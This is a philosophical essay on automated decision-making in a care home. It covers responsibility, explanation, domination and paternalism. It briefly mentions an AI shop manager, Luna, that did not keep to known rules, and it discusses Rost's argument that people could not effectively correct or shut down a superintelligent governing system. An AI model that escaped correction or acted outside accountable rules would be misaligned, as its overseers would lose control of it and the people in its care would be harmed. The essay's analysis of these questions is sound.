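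Traffic lights already work this way. When a driver stops at a red light at an empty crossroads, as she should, she is following an order from the highway authority, and she can complain there if the light never changes. Nobody thinks the light itself is entitled to her obedience. The timetable at Marsh Lane could likewise be the company's order, provided the company accepts it as its own.

(Software could also staff the complaints office. If it reliably reversed bad decisions, a resident who only wanted his visitor might be satisfied. Someone who thought the complaints software was itself unfair would have nowhere else to go, so at some point there would still need to be a person.)

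### Rule by nobody

Institutions don't always accept decisions as their own. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, a system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that need not account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one who could even be asked to answer for what it does.

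Marsh Lane could become like this without anybody lying. When Mr Dunne asks why the garden door is locked, the care assistant points to the screen. The manager says the company chose the system, the company says the vendor designed it, and the vendor's engineer says the company asked for fewer falls. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility behind a technology. Even if nobody at Marsh Lane intends to do that, Mr Dunne is still passed from one person to the next without getting an answer.

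Arendt's description is exaggerated, at least for ordinary bureaucracies. Offices keep files and officials sign letters, so a persistent complainant can often find out who decided. Software might even make this easier, since a log can record who raised the weight on falls and when, whereas a manager may not remember why she started locking the door at nine. If nobody can be found to answer for an automated system, that is usually because of how people have organized its use.

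Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that accountability is part of governing, and so a human must remain answerable for a "non-delegable core" of decisions, however capable the system becomes. Their argument doesn't depend on machines judging badly. Their proposal concerns states, but a care home that decides who may leave the building at night has some of the same power over the people inside.

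### Does a decision need a mind behind it?

An institution can avoid answering for a decision more directly by denying that it made one. The Australian Taxation Office succeeded with this argument in the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for paying late. In November 2014 his accountant asked the Tax Office to cancel the interest. An officer spoke to them both, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, issued under a Deputy Commissioner's name, said the Tax Office would accept $839,115.43, described as including interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. The officer hadn't read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The Tax Office later maintained that it had not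 yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part.

All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their view that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter looked like such a manifestation, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no power to cancel so much. Pintarich then failed to get permission to appeal to the High Court, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

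Justice Kerr dissented. The officer had the power to cancel the interest, had the request before him, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates one thing and signs another without checking. In his view, an agency can't disown something it has issued in the form of a decision by saying that its officer had something else in mind. A court's order is still an order when the judge has made a slip, and the court corrects it by a separate process. Kerr also observed that government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and that the Business Names Registration Act 2011 expressly allowed computer programs to make some. He wrote that the law's idea of a decision "cannot be static". He doubted the majority's view that cases like Pintarich's would be rare.

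The ruling is narrow. A person was handling the request, so the court was not considering a system that decided by itself, and it did not rule out legislation that lets programs decide. Pintarich's lawyers raised contract and estoppel (roughly, holding someone to a representation that another person relied on) too late for the court to consider them. The majority's test also has some merit, because Parliament gave the power to cancel interest to officials who were supposed to consider each case, and one might not want a badly chosen template to exercise it for them.

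The test works less well for automated systems more generally, though. If a decision needs a mind, and no person at Marsh Lane considered whether Mr Dunne's daughter could visit, then nobody has refused her. She would have no refusal to respect, but the door would still be locked and she would have no decision to appeal against. The rule favours whoever controls the lock, because their software's outputs may not count as decisions. Kerr's approach binds an institution to what it issues until it openly corrects it, so the daughter could argue with the institution.

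### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Suppose the company accepts that the refusal is its own. It may still be unable to explain it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, published in 2016, argues that this kind of failure endangers the legitimacy of public decisions. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. He sets aside worries about secret data collection and concentrates on opacity, the possibility that people can't understand how the system reasons. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

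1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for people to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems is a threat to legitimate decision-making.

The first premise rests on Danaher's view that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results, so good results can't make up for every defect of procedure. He rejects judging by results alone because a court could then justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. He also thinks procedures aren't enough, since a respectful process would then be legitimate even if it clearly led to disaster.

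Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's "chaotic storage". Some of the company's warehouses put items on whatever shelf has space, so workers can't find anything without a program's directions. They know what the arrangement is for but could never keep track of it themselves. Danaher expects the same to happen on a larger scale in government, because companies and agencies protect their systems with secrecy laws, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers may be unable to interpret, and each new algorithm sits on top of many others.

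Danaher argues that respect for people as equals requires that they be able to examine the factors a system uses, though not every detail. He thinks it isn't enough for them to know roughly what the system does, for example that a tax program picks out likely evaders. He also considers whether the real threat comes from the programmers. If it does, he says, algocracy becomes a kind of rule by experts, which is no more legitimate, and in any case the programmers may not understand the system either.

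The second premise describes a tendency that a particular institution can avoid. Marsh Lane could use a short points score that anyone could check by hand, though it might be less accurate. The demand for participation is also a weaker objection in a care home than in a legislature. Mr Dunne had no part in writing the old manager's timetable, so the software has not taken that from him. But he could ask her why the door opened at eight, and now nobody in the building knows. This loss of understanding is the more serious part of Danaher's complaint for people in institutions.

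Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling these systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He treats opacity as one serious drawback to weigh against such benefits, so he concludes only that algocracy threatens legitimacy, not that it can never be legitimate.

### To whom do the powerful owe explanations?

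The obvious person to receive an explanation is the one the decision affects. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases an individual right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to pursue those interests within an institution. Mr Dunne can plan around the rule about visitors if he knows it, and he can argue that it shouldn't apply to him if he also knows its purpose.

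Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the powerful owe explanations to the political community as well, and primarily to it. In one of his examples, a town appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't find out whether she is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you. The example supports his general requirement that any reasonably competent member of a governed community must be able to work out whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority.

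Lazar concludes that officials don't have to explain every decision, as long as they can do so on request, and that the explanation need not describe the inside of a model. The community needs to know which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the outcome, and which people contributed to it. It also needs an audit trail from the decision back to whoever authorised it. As an example of a rule exposed by an explanation, Lazar cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent people on benefits debt notices based on an unlawful method of averaging their income.

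Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, reaches a similar position by appealing to the value of a community's autonomy. He compares a public whose policies come from an AI to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer could fairly feel wronged even if she would have chosen the same furniture. Slater accepts that an AI may propose policies if the community then authorises them, but he holds that people can't authorise what nobody has explained to them.

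Lazar grants that a sick person might prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, but suggests that medicine is unusual because trials can verify the treatment, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Some decisions at Marsh Lane come close to meeting these conditions, since the company can count falls and nobody wants them. The visiting rule doesn't, because no trial has measured how much an evening with his daughter matters to Mr Dunne, and the company saves money on staff if she stays away.

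People, too, often don't know why they decided something. Lazar replies that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what went on in anyone's mind, by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike. This seems right, but it also lowers the standard for machines, which can meet it without anyone understanding each of a model's internal steps.

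Lazar's most surprising claim is that when an official makes a justified decision without the authority to make it, the person affected often has no valid complaint, though the rest of the community clearly does. This is hard to accept in a care home. If a stranger who didn't work at Marsh Lane locked Mr Dunne's door for good reasons, Mr Dunne would be the first to object, and surely not only as a member of the public.

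But Lazar regards his argument as complementing Vredenburgh's, and the two kinds of explanation reveal different things. Mr Dunne may learn from an explanation of the refusal that his daughter can't come because visits end at nine. The residents, their families and the inspectors all need to know that the system turns away nine in ten of the visitors who work evenings, which only someone with figures for the whole building could discover.

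### Can the operator owe what the system cannot?

The argument so far has assumed that somebody has a duty to explain, which Mikhail Volkov questions in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He thinks opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of rulers' obligations to the public. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant way. A minister who conceals her reasons breaks a duty to the citizens who must live with her decision. But if a program has no duties, it can't break them by being opaque, and Danaher's argument against it loses much of its force.

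The natural response is that the operator has the duties. The company chose to use the software, profits from it and can switch it off. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system can violate these duties, which concern both what decision-makers find out and how they act on it. On this view, the company can't get rid of its duty to consider Mr Dunne by giving the decision to something that has no duties. Similarly, an employer who sends an untrained temp to look after a patient still has a duty to that patient.

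Even if the company can't explain the system either, it still owes Mr Dunne an explanation. People usually have no duty to do what they can't, but the company knew, or should have known, that it would have to account for its decisions when it bought a system that nobody in the building could explain. A man who promises the same car to two people can't excuse himself by saying he can't deliver it to both. The company should have demanded the information from the vendor or chosen a simpler system. If it can now do neither, it should stop using the system for decisions that need explaining.

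This response covers every case described so far, since Amazon, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, UnitedHealth and Andon Labs could each bear the duties. It also needs something like Kerr's view of decisions, because an operator that is allowed to disown its software's output will say it has nothing to explain.

It does not cover a machine that governs with no operator above it, which is the case Volkov's argument fits best. One could blame whoever set the machine up, but they might be long dead. Volkov doesn't conclude that such a machine would be legitimate, only that its illegitimacy would need a different basis. Darwall's view provides one. On that view, the machine would have no standing to make demands of people because they could make no claims on it. A follower of Raz could reject this, since Raz never thought authority had to be mutual. But Raz does require that people be able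 to know that the authority serves their reasons, and if the machine owed them no explanation, they would have to find this out for themselves.

### When the system refuses a visitor

Suppose Mr Dunne asks for his daughter to visit at half past nine on Thursday, and the system refuses. A person at Marsh Lane would have to be able to tell him the following, whether or not the law requires it.

| What Mr Dunne needs to know | Who should tell him |
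|---|---|
| That the system has refused the visit, and whether this applies only to Thursday | The care assistant on duty, at once |
| Which rule it applied and which facts about him it used, such as a note that he slept badly after an earlier visit | The manager, before Thursday evening |
| What would change the answer, such as meeting in the front lounge instead of his room | The manager, at the same time |
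| Why the rule exists, and who decided how much his sleep should count against his daughter's company | The company, after asking the vendor if necessary |
| What entitles the company to turn away his visitors at all | The company |
| Who can reverse the refusal, and how quickly | The care assistant on duty, at once |

He needs the facts about himself, because he may be the only person who can see that they are wrong. Perhaps he slept badly that night because of his hip. He doesn't need the vendor's code or a list of a thousand weights. If the refusal concerns someone else's private affairs, such as a complaint from the resident in the next room, the manager can give him the reason without the name. A resident with dementia might need a relative or an advocate to hear this on her behalf.

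Someone must be able to reverse the refusal in time. The manager can lift a refusal that covers the whole winter, and only the company can change the rule for everyone. But if his daughter is already at the door at half past nine, a review the next morning is too late. The care assistant on duty must be able to let her in, with a key or code that works without the vendor's help. The assistant should have to record why she used it, and the manager should have to record her reasons if she upholds the system's refusal. If only the override has to be explained, a tired assistant at the end of a shift will find it easier to leave the door shut.

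## Is life under a well-meaning system still domination?

Suppose the company that owns Marsh Lane now does everything its critics ask. It explains each refusal, keeps someone on duty who can let a visitor in, and has the garden door open for Mr Dunne at four. He gets up when he likes and sees his daughter when she can come. He could still complain that he has all this only as long as the company lets him.

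This is a complaint about domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party.

### The kindly master

Republicans often explain domination by describing a slave whose master is kind. The master has a legal right to whip him but leaves him alone, and the slave spends most days as he pleases. If freedom only meant that nobody was interfering, he would be fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on that view, a slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side would become freer as his flattery improved. Republicans accept that he would be better off but deny that he would be freer. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from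 slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself, "not its mere incidents". Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive the idea, told Persuasion that for the Romans, being free basically meant having no boss.

A resident could get into a similar position with software. Suppose the system unlocks the garden earlier for people whose sleep records look good, and Mr Dunne discovers that it counts lying still as sleep. When he wakes at three, he lies motionless until the door opens. His mornings improve, but he now spends part of every night keeping still to improve his sleep record.

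In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates you in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will. An agent interferes if it removes an option, replaces it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. The employer still dominates the worker, who can speak only with the employer's permission.

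Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as how to manage their own affairs and whom to associate with. He thinks people are protected well enough when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The company's power over the order of baths is probably harmless by this standard, but its power over whether Mr Dunne goes outdoors or sees his daughter is not.

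### Can software do anything "at will"?

If a program only applies the manager's rules, any domination is the manager's. A system that has learned its behaviour is a harder case. Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents those circumstances. His examples are groups of people, such as a local council, but the definition doesn't mention consciousness. A system that adjusts forty timetables to prevent falls might count as an agent.

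Republicans don't treat the kindly master's good character as protection for the slave, because nobody else can make him keep to it. Training a system to be considerate is much like bringing up a master to be kind. One could object that such a system never acts at will, because it always does what its training disposed it to do, but the master also acts from dispositions, which he owes partly to his upbringing. Luna, the AI shop manager, said it wouldn't fire people lightly, and a kindly master could say much the same. It made a difference that Andon Labs could overrule Luna, but the staff had no such power.

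Pettit adds that an agent dominates people only if it knows it has the means to interfere with them, a condition some software may not meet. A system that predicts falls and calculates opening times may have no representation of its power over Mr Dunne, but the company knows exactly what it can do to him.

### The moody supervisor and the operator

Suppose instead that, before the system came, a night manager called Mrs Hale held the key to the garden door. She let Mr Dunne out at four if she was in a good mood, so he admired the photographs of her dogs and didn't complain about the soup. The software that replaced her opens the door for everyone at six every day, and the time is posted in the hall. He gets out two hours later than he did on her good days, but he can now complain about the soup without risking his time in the garden.

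Many republicans would say that the timetable dominates him less than Mrs Hale did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedural account on which power isn't arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows them. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not unreasonable. This is a good argument for automating some kinds of supervision, such as sharing out overtime, where a human supervisor might favour her friends. But it supports only systems that keep to rules people know, and Luna didn't keep to such rules.

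Known rules can also leave people with very little choice. People in a community where fixed rules settled every detail of daily life might be free of arbitrary power and still find life unbearable. Mr Dunne would have reason to object if the notice in the hall gave the opening time as noon, even if nobody could change that time on a whim.

The opposite view is that the timetable's consistency protects nobody, because the company can rewrite it at any time. People who knew how Immigration and Customs Enforcement's risk program worked in 2016 would have been wrong about it a year later, after the agency stopped it from recommending release. The company may reply that it has no plans to change anything. But Pettit distinguishes the possibility that someone might gain power over you from the case where someone can already interfere with you. Hackers might one day take over the locks at Marsh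 Lane, and the precautions against that should depend on how likely it is. The company already has the password, so it has power over Mr Dunne now, even if it is unlikely to use that power.

Both views are right, because they concern different relationships. The software frees Mr Dunne from Mrs Hale but not from the company, which could always have told her to keep the door locked. It may also strengthen the company's power over him, because getting rid of petty tyrants may remove people who would have resisted the company. Mrs Hale could have refused a cruel order, or followed it and left a window open. Software is much less likely to do either, and the company can change the timetable in all its homes overnight.

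Republicans would try to solve this by limiting the company's power over Mr Dunne. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, they aim to make a master less of a master rather than a better person. The company could agree not to change Mr Dunne's door times without his consent and a month's notice, and give an inspector the power to enforce this. It could then no longer change them at will. Training the software to be more considerate would be an attempt to improve the master.

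An enforceable rule may be enough on the procedural account. Other republicans hold a democratic account, on which power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from drinking, but on her instructions. The lock on Mr Dunne's door would be similar if he had started sleepwalking and asked for the door to stay locked until four, but not if an inspector had approved the lock without asking him. This is one reason democratic authorisation matters to these republicans.

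Some care home residents need somebody who can stop them from walking into the road. Critics of republicanism raise a similar point about parents, who have great power over their children in relationships that are usually very good for the children. Republicans reply that a relationship can be good as a whole and still be better with less arbitrary power. Children's rights, for example, improved family life without ending parents' authority. A care home can likewise keep the power to stop a confused resident at the door while letting her family see and challenge each use of it.

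### One system everywhere

Mr Dunne could escape the company's power by moving to another home, but this would only help if other homes made their decisions differently. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examine what happens when institutions all decide the same way, mainly in hiring and lending. They call a decision arbitrary, roughly, when it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. An example is an employer's decision to hire only people who wear purple shoelaces.

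They argue that a single decision of this kind usually wrongs nobody. The employer is harming his own business, and applicants have no general right that he pursue his interests efficiently. (He may wrong them in other ways, for example by discriminating on grounds of race or dropping criteria that he advertised.)

Machine learning can produce criteria like this by accident. One system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to distinguish scans made in the ambulance, which were marked PORTABLE, from those made in the hospital. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to come by ambulance. A hiring program can pick up an equally irrelevant pattern, and many employers may buy the same program. Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used one firm's software to screen candidates.

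Suppose that in each of two towns, 1,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. In the first town, the employers make their mistakes independently. In the second, all ten use one system and reject the same people.

| | Ten independent employers | Ten employers using one system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | About 2,000 | 2,000 |
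| People whom no employer wrongly rejects | About 107 | 800 |
| People whom every employer wrongly rejects | Almost certainly none | 200 |

The employers are equally accurate in both towns, and most applicants do better in the second. But 200 people there can't get past any employer's screening, whereas a given applicant in the first town has about a one in ten million chance of being shut out this way. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting people out of an important part of life on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion can't justify it, and even one that serves the employers well may not.

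Managers share prejudices, so real employers' mistakes were never fully independent, and most towns without such software would fall somewhere between the two columns. Using several vendors might not help much, since programs trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models of similar accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. If the models make different mistakes, this spreads rejections across more people without increasing the total. The method would suit job applications better than daily life at Marsh Lane, where nobody would want a random choice of model to determine each morning whether the door opens.

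This need not involve domination, since the 200 people could be shut out without anyone knowing. But the vendor gains a power that none of the employers had, because it can close all ten firms to someone by changing one criterion. The same could happen to Mr Dunne if every care home nearby uses software that marks people who get up at four as likely to wander. He could then move to another home and still be locked out of the garden.

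### Inferior to whom?

Niko Kolodny thinks inferiority explains what is wrong with being ruled better than domination does. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he argues that each of us has a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. One person can stand above another by having more power over him, by giving orders that people generally follow, or by enjoying more respect and courtesy. The relationship must be ongoing and between individual human beings, so Kolodny writes that it "seems a category mistake" to ask whether you are inferior to Procter and Gamble.

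Asking whether Mr Dunne is inferior to a scheduling system seems to be the same mistake. Kolodny's account of offices makes this view more tempting. He thinks you can be under an official's power without being her inferior, provided that her office exists for impersonal reasons and she uses no more discretion than those reasons require. You are then subject to the office more than to her. In one of his cases, a boss has good business reasons either to fire an employee or to keep him, and threatens to fire him unless he washes the boss's car. The boss could have fired him outright without wronging him, but does wrong him by using the office for a private purpose. Software has no private purposes, so it looks like an office with no official.

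The obvious reply is that people control the software. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a relationship with a company or a bot can so far be reduced to relationships with the people who steer the company or who design or deploy the bot, though he allows that generative AI may change this. Kolodny similarly holds that you can't be inferior to the state, though you can be inferior to the officials who decide what it does. If the owner of Marsh Lane has the software schedule his aunt for the first bath every morning, the other residents are under his power, even though the software draws up the rota.

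This reply is less convincing when the people are hard to identify. The engineer who weighed falls against walks in the garden may never have heard of Mr Dunne, so it is a stretch to say they have an ongoing relationship. He is more plausibly inferior to the company's managers, who know the residents and could change the setting.

Pettit objects that the powerful can too easily remove a complaint about inferiority. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora would have no complaint of inferiority if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted his power, even though he would still have that power. A well-meaning operator of an automated system could escape the complaint in the same way.

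Kolodny objects that if the ability to interfere were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, because any crowd of neighbours could gang up on them. Pettit answers that no agent has this power until the neighbours form a group and know what they could do together. This seems right, but it doesn't clear the company of domination, because the company is already organised and knows what it can do.

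The two views differ most about a machine that no person can change, like the ones that run whole societies in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Kolodny could say that people under such a machine have no complaint of inferiority, though they could still complain about bad conditions, as a self-employed person can. Pettit holds that any agent can dominate, whether or not it ranks above anyone, and his view seems to fit this case better. A machine that watches Mr Dunne and responds to what he does gives him a reason to lie still at three in the morning, even if no person controls it. Snow can also keep him indoors, but it doesn't give him that reason. Still, people hate taking orders partly because somebody thinks himself above them, and a machine might spare them that.

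### Rulers that nobody can understand

Contracts and inspectors protect residents only if somebody can tell what the system is doing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of governance have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding, and examines what happens to those theories without that assumption. The paper is a preprint that analyses concepts and historical cases and reports no experiment. Rost directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI.

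Rost assesses institutions on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the institution, non-domination, limits on its scope, and how well the wider system copes if the institution fails. He first applies each dimension to an existing or historical institution. For example, central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators can check inflation against the target, question the bankers and influence who replaces them. Roman dictators had full authority in an emergency for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned within sixteen days, as soon as he had ended the emergency.

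He then applies all six dimensions to an imagined superintelligent system with limited constitutional authority, assuming that it tries to do its job. He finds that any version of this arrangement would fail on four of them. Better design might fix two, the limits on scope and the ability to cope with failure. He argues that the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new theory, because a right to overrule the system means little if people can't tell when to use it or make it effective. He also finds that checks that used to work separately would fail together. Legislators can still question and replace the leaders of a secretive central bank, but nearly all checks on the imagined system depend on people being able to evaluate it.

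Rost considers the objection that his framework was bound to produce this result, and replies that applying it to existing institutions gave mixed results. This is only a partial answer, because he defines a "radical" gap in ability as one large enough to weaken the safeguards that work in those institutions. It is then true almost by definition that a radical gap weakens them. The claim that the safeguards would fail together is more informative. Greater ability also isn't enough for domination. For example, a program that beats everyone at chess has no power over Mr Dunne unless someone connects it to the locks.

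Rulers and ruled also haven't always understood each other as well as Rost suggests. Many people in care homes have dementia and can't follow their manager's reasoning. They rely on relatives, inspectors and judges, who can follow it and overrule her. Those relatives, inspectors and judges could probably check the present system at Marsh Lane if the vendor let them see how it worked. But they would understand the decisions of a system like the one Rost imagines no better than the residents do.

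## Can a system decide what is good for the people in its care?

An inspector who understood everything the system at Marsh Lane did would still need to know what it was supposed to achieve. The company says the system works for the residents' welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. That description could cover three different powers.

A system can have three powers over the welfare of the people in its care. It can measure their welfare, for instance by recording how Mrs Pell sleeps. It can choose the means to it, such as giving her an earlier supper because she sleeps better after one. It can also define it, by deciding that a good night's sleep matters more for her than a late evening with her old neighbour. Nurses and care homes have always measured people's welfare and chosen the means to it, and most people are glad when they do it well. The power to define welfare is harder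 to justify. It is also easier to overlook, because operators often exercise it when they think they are only setting up measurements.

### What welfare might be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful, and sorts the main theories into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. An example shows how the theories differ. Mrs Pell's old neighbour has become too ill to telephone, so a chatbot rings her every evening in the neighbour's voice. She enjoys the calls and never finds out that the caller is a chatbot.

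For a hedonist, only pleasure and pain matter in the end, so Mrs Pell's life goes as well as if the calls were real. On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She wants to talk to her neighbour, and she isn't, although she thinks she is. On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are usually on the list, and the chatbot has left her with less of both.

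Each theory gives the company a different claim to make for the system. If hedonism is true, software might predict how something will feel to Mrs Pell, or even record how it felt, more accurately than she can. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found in 1996 that patients' memories of a painful medical procedure depended mostly on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. A system that tracked her discomfort minute by minute might therefore give a better account of her week than she could. But it would be much odder for the company to tell her that she was not in pain when she said she was.

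On a desire theory, software might be better than Mrs Pell at working out how to get what she wants, but what she wants is up to her. Many desire theorists add that the desires that count are those she would have if she were fully informed. This gives the company far more room to make its own claims about what is good for her. Such claims are difficult to disprove because nobody can observe the fully informed Mrs Pell.

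An objective-list theory leaves the most room of all, because on that theory someone's considered aims can simply be wrong. A home that believed friendship was good for everybody could send a contented recluse to bingo. But the list might also include running one's own life, and then the home would harm the recluse in one way while helping him in another. (Raz relied on a similar idea in his independence condition.)

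Whichever theory is true, Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss remains.

### How measurement defines

The company has to decide whether to lock the garden doors at Marsh Lane. It scores each policy out of ten for safety, liberty and companionship, then combines the scores.

| Policy | Safety | Liberty | Company of others | Total with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | Total with equal weights |
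|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6.75 | About 7.7 |
| Doors locked | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 | About 5.7 |

Locking ranks higher with the first set of weights and lower with the second, though the scores are the same. If liberty and company share the remaining weight equally, locking ranks higher whenever safety's weight is above 0.6. Raising that weight from 0.55 to 0.65 would therefore keep forty people out of the garden.

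The scores themselves also contain judgements. If the engineer who designed the safety scale had considered occasional falls slightly less serious and given open doors 7.5 instead of 6, opening the doors would win by 7.8 to 7.5, even with a weight of 0.7 on safety. The calculation also leaves out anything that has no column. Mr Dunne likes to be outdoors before it gets light, but the "liberty" column covers only his freedom to go out.

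The company could leave the weights to a large language model, but a hospital that used the model without choosing any weights would still be applying the model's own. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that such models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient in dilemmas about treating rare diseases. That priority may or may not be a mistake. A language model also wrote the dilemmas, and the study did not compare the answers with those of patients or clinicians.

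As with voting, residents could set the weights together for shared matters such as heating the lounge, but Mr Dunne is the obvious person to say how much his own mornings matter to him. The company might object that it would have to look after him if he broke his hip, and that it might face a lawsuit. Those are real costs, but they fall on the company, so it should argue openly for considering them instead of adding them to a score for his welfare.

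### Against being made happy

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant describes a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children. They have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness to want their happiness at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism". The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that he did not think the happiness of citizens was a proper aim of the state.

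A care home is different, because its purpose is to look after people, and that includes attending to their happiness. Aiming at residents' welfare therefore isn't enough to make Kant's objection apply to the company at Marsh Lane. The objection applies if the company also claims the last word on what their welfare is, because the residents then depend on its judgement and kindness in the way Kant describes.

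John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the only good reason to use power over someone against his will is to prevent harm to others. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) calls this principle "almost axiomatic in bioethics". Mill defended it partly by arguing that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. That assumption was safer in 1859 than it is at Marsh Lane, where software has recorded every night Mr Dunne has slept there. Better data might defeat Mill's case if this were his only argument.

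But Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, and that judgement improves only with use. (He excluded children, whose judgement has yet to develop.) Making a system more accurate doesn't answer either point, and it may strengthen the second, because residents then have less reason to practise making their own decisions.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers can coerce people while denying that they are doing so. People often distinguish a higher, rational self from a lower self at the mercy of impulse. Rulers can identify someone's "real self" with whatever they think he ought to want, force him to do it, and insist that they are not forcing him because he really wants it. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to pretending that it isn't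 coercion. If the company locks Mr Dunne in, it should tell him that it is overruling him, not that he would have stayed in bed if he had been better informed.

C. S. Lewis raised a similar worry about prisons in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949). He criticised the view that punishing people because they deserve it is mere revenge, and that the only decent aims of punishment are to deter others and cure the offender. Lewis thought this view removed the prisoner's main protection, even though it sounds kinder. Anyone can ask whether ten years is more than a thief deserves, but if the thief is treated as a patient, experts decide whether he is cured, and they can keep him until they are satisfied. If a prison released people when a program rated them as reformed, a prisoner would have no release date to look forward to, and he couldn't complain that he had served too long for what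 he did.

Lewis was right that treatment needs a limit that doesn't depend on whether the people giving it are satisfied, though one can want a limit on sentences without believing that anyone deserves to suffer. He also wrote that a tyranny sincerely exercised for the good of its victims "may be the most oppressive" of all, because the tyrants have the approval of their own consciences. That is probably an exaggeration, since most prisoners would rather have an earnest reformer than a guard who beats them. A limit on treatment matters at least as much with software, which doesn't tire and could keep adjusting someone's treatment for thirty years.

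### A will that settles the matter

Suppose the company responds to these criticisms by raising the weight on liberty until the garden door opens for Mr Dunne at four. The company is now doing what he wants because he wants it. Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that one can do this and still fail to respect someone.

Groll compares two hospital patients who need a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and doesn't properly understand the risks and benefits. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions.

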